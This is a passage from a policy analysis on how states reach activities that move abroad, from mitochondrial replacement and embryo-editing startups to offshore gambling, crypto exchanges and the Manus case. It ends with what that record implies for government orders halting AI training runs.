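After Zhang's team published its account in a medical journal, Norbert Gleicher and colleagues wrote that splitting the work between two countries "clearly established intent to breach FDA guidelines". *First Birth Following Spindle Cell Transfer*, a reply published by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says the critics appeared to be misinformed about those guidelines.

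Zhang's defenders make two arguments about the wording of the budget clause. *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy* argues that the technique swaps whole mitochondria and does not modify any genome, so Congress's phrase doesn't cover it. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano make the narrower argument that even if the technique is a modification, it isn't heritable when the embryo is male. Zhang's patient had a boy. The FDA accepted neither reading and told Zhang that his proposed research would involve a genetically modified embryo of the kind Congress meant.

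Both arguments are reasonable, but they would help Zhang less than they seem to. If the clause didn't apply, the FDA could have considered an application for a trial, but that wouldn't have allowed a clinic to go ahead without one. The FDA's complaint about the embryo itself rested on older drug law, which requires a licence or an authorised trial for cells that have been more than "minimally" manipulated in a laboratory.

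A stronger defence would have been to deny that an embryo is a drug. Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, is careful to write that the FDA "claims jurisdiction" over new fertility techniques. Zhang backed down, so no judge had to decide the point in his case. The FDA has shown it will go to court over other cell treatments, and in 2026 it won a permanent injunction against a group of stem-cell clinics in California after a lengthy case, as Foong (2026) reports in *At last*.

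### Mexico's rules, and what the visit cost

Mexico had no law specifically on mitochondrial replacement, but Zhang was wrong if he meant that it had no rules. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano argued that his team had broken federal regulations on assisted-fertilisation research. *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction* identifies the provision as Article 56, which permits such research only for infertility that doctors can't treat in another way. The Jordanian mother had been able to conceive and wanted to avoid passing on a disease.

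That analysis assumed the whole procedure had taken place in Guadalajara. Zhang's team then revealed it had manipulated the eggs in New York, and Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano published a correction in October 2017. The case against Zhang under Mexican law is weaker if the Guadalajara clinic only thawed and transferred an embryo, although the transfer was arguably part of the same experiment. The clinic's ethics board in Mexico had approved the method, but no American ethics board approved the work done in New York.

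Mexico had little to gain from hosting one embryo transfer, which brought it neither a new laboratory nor trained staff, whereas Antigua got jobs and licence fees from its betting sites. Chan and colleagues call the practice "scientific tourism" and argue that it hurts researchers who live in the host country. Mexican conservatives already wanted to restrict embryo research, and the publicity gave them an argument. Nature's *Reports of ‘three-parent babies’ multiply* said within weeks that politicians were considering new limits. If such a law passes, Mexican scientists without foreign money often can't move their work elsewhere as a visiting team can.

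### Clinics that don't need American permission

Nature found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas advertising the technique as a way to increase the chances of having a baby. One in Kyiv charges from $7,400, less than a tenth of Darwin Life's top price. A STAT investigation found that clinics now routinely sell the technique to travelling patients, according to a November 2026 summary by Emma McDonald Kennedy.

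Nobody has a reliable count of the births, so there is no leakage rate to compare with the gambling figures. The FDA's letter to Zhang didn't state how many embryos he had exported.

Most of this trade no longer serves the original medical purpose. Human evidence that the technique helps women with poor-quality eggs is limited, though Macintosh argues that recent studies show it can and that American rules harm these women. Science and Technology Daily, retelling Nature's investigation, describes a 2023 study of 25 women in which three of the six aged under 36 gave birth, as did three of the 19 aged 36 to 39. In a 2019 study, one of 30 participants gave birth. Neither study had a control group, so nobody knows how many would have had a baby with ordinary IVF.

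The FDA can do little to a clinic in Kyiv that has no American office, staff or investors. The agency could act against an American business that recruited patients for the clinic, but couples can find the clinic's website themselves, and the budget clause does not punish them for travelling.

### American funding limits and stem-cell scientists

Scientists obtain human embryonic stem cells by taking apart an embryo a few days old. The cells can grow into almost any tissue, and one embryo can supply a line of cells that laboratories keep growing for years. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

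Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, became the best-known scientist to leave. He moved to Cambridge, where British law allowed the work and public funders would support it. He announced his plans in July 2001, a few weeks before Bush announced the new limits. His case shows that uncertainty at home and better support abroad could lead a prominent scientist to move, but it doesn't show what effect the limits had once they were in force.

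One departure also can't show whether stem-cell scientists were leaving more often than other researchers. In a 2006 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, the policy researcher Aaron Levine compared American stem-cell scientists with biomedical researchers in less disputed fields. He found signs that foreign institutions were recruiting the stem-cell scientists more heavily. The comparison group makes this better evidence than an anecdote, but not every job offer leads to a move, and a fashionable new field would attract more offers under any funding policy.

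Scientists also had easier options than emigrating. In 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, so a researcher in Boston could avoid the federal limits by moving to San Francisco. Some could stay where they were and raise private money, as long as they kept the new work separate from anything with a federal grant. President Barack Obama lifted Bush's limits in 2009.

A funding rule is a fairly effective way to slow research, because scientists who want the grant have to follow its conditions and the government doesn't need to find or prosecute anyone. It is a weak way to stop research, because it has no effect on laboratories with other sources of money.

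### Germany's attempt to follow its scientists

Germany used criminal law to restrict stem-cell research. It already banned creating stem cells from embryos, and the Stem Cell Act of 2002 let scientists import foreign lines only with a permit and only if the lines dated from before January 1, 2002. Anyone who imported or used stem cells without a permit risked up to three years in prison.

General rules of German criminal law could extend that risk to work abroad. For example, a biologist in Munich might design an experiment that a team in Edinburgh carries out on a line created in 2004. The experiment is legal in Britain, but the biologist could face charges in Germany for taking part from there. Professors who were civil servants also had reason to worry about work they did on official visits abroad.

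The threat was poorly suited to stopping researchers from leaving. A German who emigrated for good and worked only in Britain was generally safe, because the work was lawful there. The people at risk were those who kept their German jobs and wanted to work with colleagues in other countries. Germany's main research funding body, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, asked parliament in 2006 to remove the threat.

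Parliament did so in 2008, when it confined the offence to stem cells located in Germany. It also moved the cut-off date to May 1, 2007, which gave German laboratories access to newer lines. Germany thus gave up a legal basis for applying its law abroad after six years, largely because it was isolating the scientists who had stayed.

### The embryo-editing companies

Gene editing changes an embryo's nuclear DNA, and any resulting child could pass on the change. Since 2024, several American companies have set out to make a business of embryo editing, and at least two were reportedly considering work abroad.

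Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that the company had been looking for countries that allow embryo editing, and that its executives had privately said a couple with a genetic disease was interested in taking part. Long told KQED that the United Arab Emirates was one possibility, but the reporters hadn't found out how the arrangement would work or where the clients would live.

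The company's own statements are more cautious. *Preimplantation embryo gene editing*, by Louisa Ghevaert Associates, quotes an October 2025 post in which the company's founder, Lucas Harrington, said it would carry out laboratory research to determine whether editing was safe. The company could still be looking for a host state, since it might do the safety research first and start pregnancies abroad later. But a reported search doesn't show that it has moved any work abroad.

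The evidence about Bootstrap Bio is similar. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) described its plans to raise money. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* says Bloomberg's reporting, based on information for investors, suggested that trials might begin in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that founder Chase Denecke wrote in 2024 that a venture capitalist had flown him to Honduras.

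| Company | Reported plan | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Possible trials in Honduras | Closed in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics | Embryo editing to prevent disease | Closed after about four months |
| Preventive | Possible work in the United Arab Emirates | Still operating |
| Origin Genomics | Work in the United States under state laws | Testing its methods on cells in New York |

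Regulators did not force either closure. Denecke said Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report. American authorities had arrested the company's former chief scientist in August 2025 on charges unrelated to embryo editing, and he pleaded not guilty. Denecke said the arrest played no part in the closure.

Manhattan Genomics broke up after its two founders disagreed about where to run the business, though apparently no government had forced the issue. Co-founder Cathy Tie returned the investors' money and started Origin Genomics in March 2026.

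The law may still have contributed indirectly. Manhattan's other founder, Eriona Hysolli, said regulatory uncertainty could discourage investors, and one venture capitalist cited ethical concerns. Denecke said few investors understood the technology or how it would make money. The prohibition probably made fundraising harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Preventive raised nearly $30 million under the same rules.

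Tie now plans to find a route inside the United States. She has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to treatments that the FDA has not approved, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Using those laws would invite a dispute with the federal government. For now, Origin is trying to prove that its technology is safe (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

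Under the reasoning in the FDA's letter to Zhang, a company that edited embryos in California and sent them to Honduras or Abu Dhabi could break American law through both the editing and the export. To avoid this, the company would have to move its laboratory abroad as well as its patients, which is much more work than finding a clinic willing to transfer the embryos.

### What clinics and scientists still need

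States have had some success in this field where the person who left, or wanted to leave, still needed something they controlled:

- **Licences and supervision.** The FDA could threaten Zhang's New York business without touching the Mexican branch. It has no such hold on the Kyiv clinic.
- **Funding.** The American limits of 2001 slowed work in federally funded laboratories, and private investors' caution hurt Bootstrap Bio. A few rich backers can undo this lever, because an early trial doesn't need many patients.
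- **Import and export controls.** Germany controlled which stem-cell lines entered the country, and the FDA objected to an embryo leaving. An embryo fits in a small frozen container, so a regulator may learn about the shipment only afterwards.
- **Journals.** Zhang wanted credit for a first in medicine, and the FDA opened its letter by citing his published article. The paper gave the agency a description of what he had done and where. Clinics that only want paying customers have less reason to publish.
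- **Professional standing.** In 2025 three gene- and cell-therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Such a call has most influence on scientists who want university posts and respectable collaborators, and very little on a founder with private money.

These levers mostly deter careful people. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, opposes the embryo-editing companies' work but told the Financial Times that they could not be stopped. Two of the four companies had closed by April 2026, so his view has been too pessimistic about them so far. One of the founders was back with a new company within months, however, so he may be right about the field.

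### Births and results that nobody can undo

A late order against a fertility experiment can prevent future pregnancies, just as a late order in a gambling case can prevent future bets, but it cannot stop the pregnancy that prompted it.

The clearest example involved no flight, since the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos in his own country. He announced the first births in 2018 and spent three years in prison. China had full control over him, but the three children had already been born by the time it punished him. Zimmer (2026) reports that He Jiankui calls them healthy, but that nobody has independently evaluated their condition.

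It is also hard to find out what happened to Zhang's patient. His team reported that the boy was healthy at seven months and planned to monitor him until he turned 18. The parents then declined further testing of his mitochondrial DNA unless it would help him medically. They had good reason to protect their son's privacy, but their decision means doctors can learn little more from the first case.

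Some harms may take years to appear. Science and Technology Daily describes a 2022 study in which mice with two kinds of mitochondrial DNA seemed healthy at birth but later developed heart problems, high blood pressure and muscle wasting. The finding may not apply to people. If it does, children born through unregistered clinics could reach adulthood before anyone connects their illness with the procedure.

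Publishing a method also makes it available to teams outside the home state's power. But Zhang was not responsible for all the later births. Researchers in Ukraine announced two pregnancies in October 2016, a few weeks after his news broke, so they must have begun their work before then. Nature had also learned of a paper claiming a birth in China. Even if the FDA had stopped Zhang in 2015, another team would probably have produced a baby with a similar technique within a year or two.

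## How often and how fast states reached those who left

Across the scored cases, states fairly often got a relocated firm to pay or comply but hardly ever stopped the activity. The delays were long, though much of that time passed before any government acted.

### The scores

The scoring follows these rules:

- The clock starts when the conduct the state objected to began. It stops when the firm complied or, failing that, when the authorities first arrested or charged someone.
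- Home states and market states have separate rows, so Terraform appears twice. A home state where the firm still had customers counts as a home state.
- "Partly" means that the state reached only some of the people or firms, or that its success didn't last. A token fine counts as no money.
- A dash means that the state wasn't seeking that result.
- An asterisk means that the activity had already ended when the state acted.

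| What moved | Home state | State scored | People | Money | Compliance | Activity | Delay (years) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trades | Sweden | Sweden | – | No | No | No | Never | About half of trading |
| Swap contracts | US | US | – | – | Partly | – | 2.8 | 10–50% at some banks |
| Online bookmakers | Britain | Britain | – | Yes | Yes | – | 15 | 2–9% |
| Radio stations | Britain | Britain | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | 3.4 | 2 of 10 stations at first |
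| World Sports Exchange | US | US | Partly | No | No | No | 1–2 | Disputed |
| BetOnSports | US | US | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | 13 | Disputed |
| Four crypto exchanges | China | China | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | 8 | Unknown |
| Bitcoin mines | China | China | – | – | Partly | Partly | Undated | 160% of computing power before the ban |
| Embryo transfer* | US | US | – | – | Yes | No | 2 | Unknown |
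| Terraform* | South Korea | South Korea | Partly | Unknown | Ended | Ended | 5 | Ended |
| NETeller | None | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 7–8 | Disputed |
| PokerStars | None | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4.5 | Disputed |
| Binance | China | US | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unknown | 6.3 | Unknown |
| OKX | China | US | – | Yes | Yes | Unknown | 7 | Unknown |
| KuCoin | China | US | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown | 7.3 | Unknown |
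| BitMEX | None | US | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | 6.8 | Unknown |
| FTX* | Hong Kong | US | Yes | Partly | Ended | Ended | 3.5 | Ended |
| Terraform* | South Korea | US | Yes | Partly | Ended | Ended | 5 | Ended |

The table gives no home state for NETeller, PokerStars and BitMEX because they weren't fleeing one. It leaves out HavenCo because no government pursued it. It also leaves out the publicly traded betting companies that quit the American market in 2006, because it's unclear what date to count from.

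Some of the scores are debatable. China wanted bitcoin miners to leave, so a miner who moved to Texas had arguably complied fully. The eight years for the crypto exchanges run from 2013, when two of them started in Beijing, to the end of 2021, when Huobi closed its mainland accounts. But Huobi and Binance had stopped some new registrations almost as soon as China widened its ban in September 2021, according to KrASIA's *Singapore gains in China's strictest crypto ban*.

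### The counts, and a different clock

| | Home states (10 rows) | The US as a market state (8 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 yes, 4 partly | 6 yes, 1 partly |
| Money | 1 yes, 1 partly, 2 no | 6 yes, 2 partly |
| Compliance | 3 yes, 4 partly, 2 no | 4 yes, 1 partly |
| Activity | 3 partly, 4 no | 2 no |
| Median delay | About 4 years | About 6½ years |

Home states scored at least one full "yes" in three of ten rows, and the United States as a market state did so in all eight of its rows. This gap reflects the United States more than home states in general, because the United States is the only market state in the table and mostly appears there because it won. Home states got compliance in three of nine rows if only a full "yes" counts, and in seven of nine if "partly" also counts.

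The delays depend even more on the counting rules. If the clock starts at the state's first formal step, such as a bill, a ban, a warrant or a lawsuit, the median delay falls from five years to about seven months across the thirteen rows that can be dated both ways. The delay for BetOnSports falls from 13 years to under three months.

The shorter delay measures how fast a government can move once it has decided to act, but it makes prosecutors look faster than they are, because they often keep charges secret until they are ready to make an arrest. This is roughly why the delay is close to zero in five of the thirteen rows, including PokerStars.

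### Crypto trading after regulatory news

Every case in the table begins with a business that was already abroad, so the table can't show how often a new rule drives business away. Feinstein and Werbach tried to measure this for crypto in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (2021). They compared 89 regulatory events, including new licensing schemes, fraud cases and rules against money laundering, with trading in bitcoin and ether, the two largest digital currencies, on 56 exchanges around the world.

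The method, called an event study, estimates how much people would normally have traded and compares that with how much they did trade around the date of the news. If a country's exchanges usually handle 1,000 bitcoin a day and handle 700 after an announcement, the abnormal volume is minus 300. Such a fall would suggest traders had left for another country or stopped trading.

Across hundreds of versions of the model, hardly any kind of event had a detectable effect on trading in the country concerned. In *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), Feinstein and Werbach argue that if even crypto traders, who can easily switch to a foreign exchange, stay put, businesses with factories and staff should be less likely to leave.

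Many of the estimates are too imprecise to make that a strong argument. The Regulatory Review's *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020), also by Feinstein and Werbach, covers 23 American events. For some of them, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from a complete halt in trading to more than a doubling. Intervals that wide can't rule out large-scale flight. The study also looks for a reaction soon after each announcement, whereas Swedish share trading took about three years to move to London.

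Feinstein and Werbach accept that a few "hard bans" did affect trading, and that many coin offerings registered outside the United States because of its securities laws. For example, the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading fell from about 90% to less than 10% within days of China's 2017 crackdown, according to *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025). Some of that trading reappeared in other currencies, such as the yen.

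Other research finds that milder rules have effects too. *Global Bitcoin Markets and Local Regulations* covers six markets that account for 99% of world trading and finds that local rules discourage trading in those markets over the longer term. BIS's *Regulating cryptocurrencies* (2018) finds that prices, trading volumes and numbers of users react substantially to regulatory news. It suggests that national rules can reach crypto markets because those markets depend on regulated banks.

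*Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* (Dufouleur, 2026) is the most useful later study because it uses the dates when rules took effect rather than when they were announced. It measures how far bitcoin's price in 22 currencies strayed from its dollar price. Regulation had a significant long-run effect, which an event study would miss, but no significant short-run effect. Partial bans, mostly on banks, pushed local prices further from the dollar price, while banking, payment and securities rules brought them closer. The study measures prices rather than volumes, so it doesn't prove that anyone left. But it suggests that the type of rule matters a good deal, and that ordinary supervision may connect a market to the rest of the world instead of driving traders away.

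Flight can also be too gradual to show up around a single date. According to FinanceFeeds' *South Koreans Sent $110B to Overseas Crypto Exchanges as Rules Lag*, South Koreans sent $110 billion to foreign crypto exchanges, largely because exchanges at home can't offer derivatives or borrowed money. The figure counts transfers, though, and some of the money may have come back.

### Banks and polluting industries

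*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tracked how much banks from 26 countries lent and invested in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. It compared the growth of these holdings with surveys of how strictly each country regulated its banks, allowing for differences in wealth, size, distance and legal protections.

Money tended to flow from strict countries to lenient ones. Capital rules make banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. When a country's rules were stricter by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between countries, its banks' foreign holdings grew 1.05 percentage points faster a year. Average growth was 2.89%, so banks with $100 billion abroad would add about $3.9 billion in a year instead of $2.9 billion. That difference is real but small compared with the normal variation in these flows, which had a standard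 deviation of 11.32 points.

Lax rules attracted much more money to countries that also had strong property and creditor rights. Sealand would have scored badly on both. Houston and colleagues can't fully rule out that governments changed their rules in response to the flows, although their results held up in several checks for this.

Business can also escape a rule without leaving the country. In Britain, regulators set capital requirements for British-owned banks and the local subsidiaries of foreign ones, but not for foreign banks' branches. *Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) found that when requirements rose, regulated banks cut their lending and the branches lent more, offsetting about a third of the cut. This is one of the few estimates of leakage that doesn't rely on guessing the size of an illegal market.

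Studies of pollution rules likewise find modest effects on average. Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental regulation and FDI*, analysed 79,696 foreign investments in manufacturing and found no significant overall effect, but in the most polluting industries, stricter rules in rich countries were associated with more investment in poorer ones. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that amendments to America's Clean Air Act led regulated multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These firms did not especially favour developing countries, which suggests they were not only looking for the weakest rules.

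Averages across industries can hide one that mostly moves. In 2009 the United States made its limit on airborne lead ten times stricter, while Mexico left its own unchanged. NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021) summarises a study by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen of what happened to the recycling of car and similar batteries, which releases a lot of lead. Lead levels fell sharply around the American plants that had to cut emissions. American exports of used batteries to Mexico rose fourfold in six years, and more babies were born underweight near the Mexican recycling plants.

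A regulator in Washington could fairly call the rule a success because it cleaned American air, as intended, but it would have partly failed if its aim had been to reduce lead poisoning everywhere. China's mining ban had a similar result.

Flight looks less common in these studies than in the table. Most rules that raise costs somewhat seem to move a few per cent of an industry. Businesses leave in large numbers when a rule bans one narrow activity or imposes heavy costs on it, and a good substitute is nearby.

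### How much weight the table can bear

Eighteen rows is a small sample, and the rows aren't independent. American authorities account for all eight market-state rows and four of the others, and three of the exchanges were escaping the same Chinese ban. Even if the eight market-state cases had been a random sample, their eight successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 31%, because at that rate all eight would still succeed about one time in twenty.

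The cases in the table are far from a random sample. South China Morning Post's *China's cryptocurrency veterans flee their home market* counted at least 21 Chinese crypto companies shunning the country after the September 2021 notice alone, but the table covers only four exchanges.

The activity column is more informative than the scores for people and money, because no row has a full "yes" for activity even though the choice of cases favours the states.

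### Conditions that went with success

Five conditions recur in the successful cases, but each has an awkward exception.

| Condition | Best support | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful way back | British bookmakers took licences and kept their customers | NETeller stopped serving Americans with no licence on offer |
| Need for the market | OKX pleaded guilty, then opened a lawful American service | World Sports Exchange needed American bettors and kept taking their bets |
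| People who travel | Police caught BetOnSports' chief executive between flights | PokerStars complied eight years before its founder's arrest |
| A cooperative host | The Bahamas handed over FTX's founder in nine days | Binance's founder left a country with no extradition treaty to plead guilty |
| Suppliers at home | Radio London lost its advertisers and closed | Hidden miners in China still found electricity |

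The conditions overlap too much to rank, since firms like the British bookmakers met several at once. A firm's need for the market can even work against the state, because a firm that cannot lawfully serve its best customers has a strong reason to keep serving them illegally.

The conditions also led to different results. A lawful way to return led mostly to compliance and payment, while travel and a cooperative host country led to arrests. All three "partly" scores for activity went to states that targeted suppliers at home: the radio ships' provisioners and advertisers, the miners' power companies, and the exchanges' banks and payment firms. The United States achieved much less with the same approach when it tried to block payments to betting sites.

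## What carries over to an order halting an AI project

The export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 came close to a halt order, but Anthropic stayed in the United States and obeyed. The nearest case of an AI company moving abroad and then facing the government it had left is Manus, a Chinese start-up that relocated to Singapore and sold itself to Meta. China made the companies undo the sale in about eight months.

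### Manus leaves China and has to leave Meta

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as market research and coding largely by itself. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces the early version to engineers at a company founded in Beijing in April 2022. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. On December 29 it announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta said no Chinese owners would remain and Manus would stop operating in China.

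Manus may have been escaping American rules as much as Chinese ones. In *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, Gordon (2026) points out that the United States largely bars investment in Chinese AI and restricts China's access to advanced chips, so becoming a Singaporean company could have helped with both. Gordon also suggests that Beijing acted partly because Manus was so plainly trying to stop being Chinese.

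The Chinese government then took these steps:

- January 2026: the commerce ministry says it will assess whether the deal complies with rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment.
- March: the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, summons Manus's Singapore-based founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and tells them they can't leave the country, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).
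- April 27: the commission prohibits the sale and orders the parties to undo it, in a one-line statement that doesn't name Meta (Michigan Public (2026)).

Meta began shutting Manus staff out of its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, former investors bought Manus back for $2 billion. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that Manus planned to delete some users' data later that month as part of the split. On September 1, Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations.

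### The levers China used

The founders were the most obvious people for officials to pressure, because they went to Beijing when summoned. The evidence that officials then restricted their travel is weaker than the headlines suggest. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal described the travel limit as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it wasn't aware of the matter.

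China could also put pressure on investors. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, which all had business in China, joined the buyback, and Tencent became the largest shareholder, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, the American fund that had been the largest shareholder before the sale, stayed out. This is consistent with China having more influence over investors with Chinese business, but Benchmark may have had other reasons.

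The commission framed its ban broadly, prohibiting the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than the purchase of shares in a Singapore company. Chambers infers that China treated the product, the technology and the team as one thing that remained Chinese after the company's address changed. This is a lawyer's reconstruction, since the decision gave no reasons and nobody can appeal it. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says the ban was probably the first publicly reported one on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021.

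On the four tests of reach, China partly reached the people and got the companies to comply. Its order concerned who owned Manus and didn't try to stop the activity, so nobody had to switch off a computer or stop developing a model. In February, while the review was under way, Manus launched new agents on the messaging app Telegram, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

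China also couldn't undo what Meta's engineers had learned, even if investors returned their shares. Manus staff had joined Meta's AI team before the order, and the two companies had about five months to share what they knew before Meta separated its systems.

Even so, eight months was fast for this kind of order. In August 2020 the United States ordered the Chinese-controlled company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. According to Chambers, the joint venture that took over the business began in January 2026, almost five and a half years later.

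### Customers and a lawful way back

Binance and PokerStars settled largely because they had valuable businesses that needed banks and lawful customers. A developer still training a new model isn't selling it yet, so a government can't cut the model off from buyers.

Large developers sell older models while they train new ones, and a home state could threaten those sales. The threat would matter a lot to a company that earns most of its revenue in that state, but much less to a start-up that relies on investors' money or a laboratory funded by a host government.

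A developer can also benefit from a model it never sells, by using it to do AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR published the study with heavy redactions, so outsiders can check only part of it. If the findings are roughly right, an order that bans only sales would leave the developer with much of the model's benefit.

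A halt order can offer developers an end date, though it can't offer a licence for the banned run, as Britain offered licences to bookmakers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would let the Commerce Department suspend dangerous models, a final order would last 90 days unless the department renewed it. A developer that expects to resume work in three months has little reason to begin a move abroad that would take longer. It loses that reason to wait if it expects the order to be renewed indefinitely.

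### Chips, power and very large sites

Governments have a stronger lever over what a training run consumes. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest sites, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November:

| Site | Power available to its computers now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
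| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. New Carlisle alone can draw about 35 times as much power as a relocated bitcoin mine with 10,000 machines. Chinese mine owners struggled to find space even for mines that size.

Sites this big are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power capacity from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80% of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But the estimates are of capacity, not actual use, and one site can run many jobs at once. An inspector would need records from inside the building to check that a particular run had stopped.

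A developer leaving the United States would also find few places with comparable capacity. North America accounts for 80% of the power planned in 2025 proposals for giant data centres (Uptime Institute, *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026). Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*, 2026).

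But a dangerous training run doesn't necessarily need the largest site. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. If a run gets 40% of that, about 32,000 H100s would cross the bill's threshold in 90 days. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they would need about 42 megawatts.

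Epoch generally leaves out sites below about 100 MW, which are harder to find. The giant sites in Liang's report, some of them still under construction, account for only about 27% of the world's AI computing capacity. Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, but it would still have about 100,000 H100-equivalents if Colossus 2 has the 1.4 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected for 2026. That would be enough for three such runs at once, although the developer would have to adapt its software to Huawei's chips.

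So control over chips and power is strongest against the very largest runs and much weaker near the bill's threshold. The gap is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the record capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a site that stands out this year may look ordinary in two years.

### A model can leave without its machines

A rival that copied Binance's software wouldn't have gotten Binance's customers, but a copy of an AI model works as well as the original. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that computers adjust during training, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run it.

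A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fits in a 2-terabyte file that a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in about 27 minutes. Resuming training takes extra data that may make the file several times larger, but the transfer would still take only hours. Like the frozen embryo that John Zhang's clinic sent to Mexico, the file could be gone before any official knew about it.

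The value of a stolen or smuggled copy of a model depends on how far the training has gone. After the first week of a six-month run, the developer still needs nearly all the computing power, so losing access to chips would stop it. In the last week, the copy is almost the finished product, and using or adapting it takes far fewer chips than training it did. A government can therefore concentrate on the hardware early in a run, but later it also has to find every copy.

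### Staff, investors and parent companies

Moving the file abroad doesn't move the people who know how to use it. Researchers have homes and families, and many want to travel or work in the home state again. The prison terms in the FRONTIER Act should deter many employees, even if the founder is willing to live as a fugitive.

The outcome is less clear when researchers simply resign. Roger Pedersen moved to Cambridge to work on stem cells legally, and an AI researcher could join a foreign laboratory in the same way, taking knowledge but no files. China has responded to this risk by extending travel limits to leading AI staff at private companies, according to a May 2026 Bloomberg report linked in *Manus splits from Meta*. American authorities would generally need criminal charges or a court order to stop someone from leaving the country.

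Investors also remain exposed, and large training runs need a lot of their money. An embryo-editing company could get by with a few rich backers, but a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips probably has investment funds, lenders and a parent company with property in the home state. An order can bind that parent and the affiliates it controls, provided it applies on the basis of ownership and not a contract the group can rewrite, as American banks did with their swap guarantees.

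### A host that wants the project

Antigua wanted to keep its betting companies but had almost no bargaining power. China or the United States could host a fleeing AI project, and both regard AI as a strategic industry. Dylan Loh, a scholar quoted in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), says the Manus decision signalled that Beijing would act to stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking abroad. A government that thinks this way is unlikely to send another country's AI researchers home.

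American officials might be just as unhelpful to China. If the Chinese government halted a dangerous project and its team fled to California, the United States might welcome them. Gordon quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country but the United States "set the global standard".

However, a powerful host may not let the developer move the project out again. The Manus founders reportedly found this out after living in Singapore. Gordon also cites a report that Beijing is considering requiring AI companies to get approval before they seek American investment. An American founder who moved to China would come under Beijing's control instead of Washington's and would have fewer chips.

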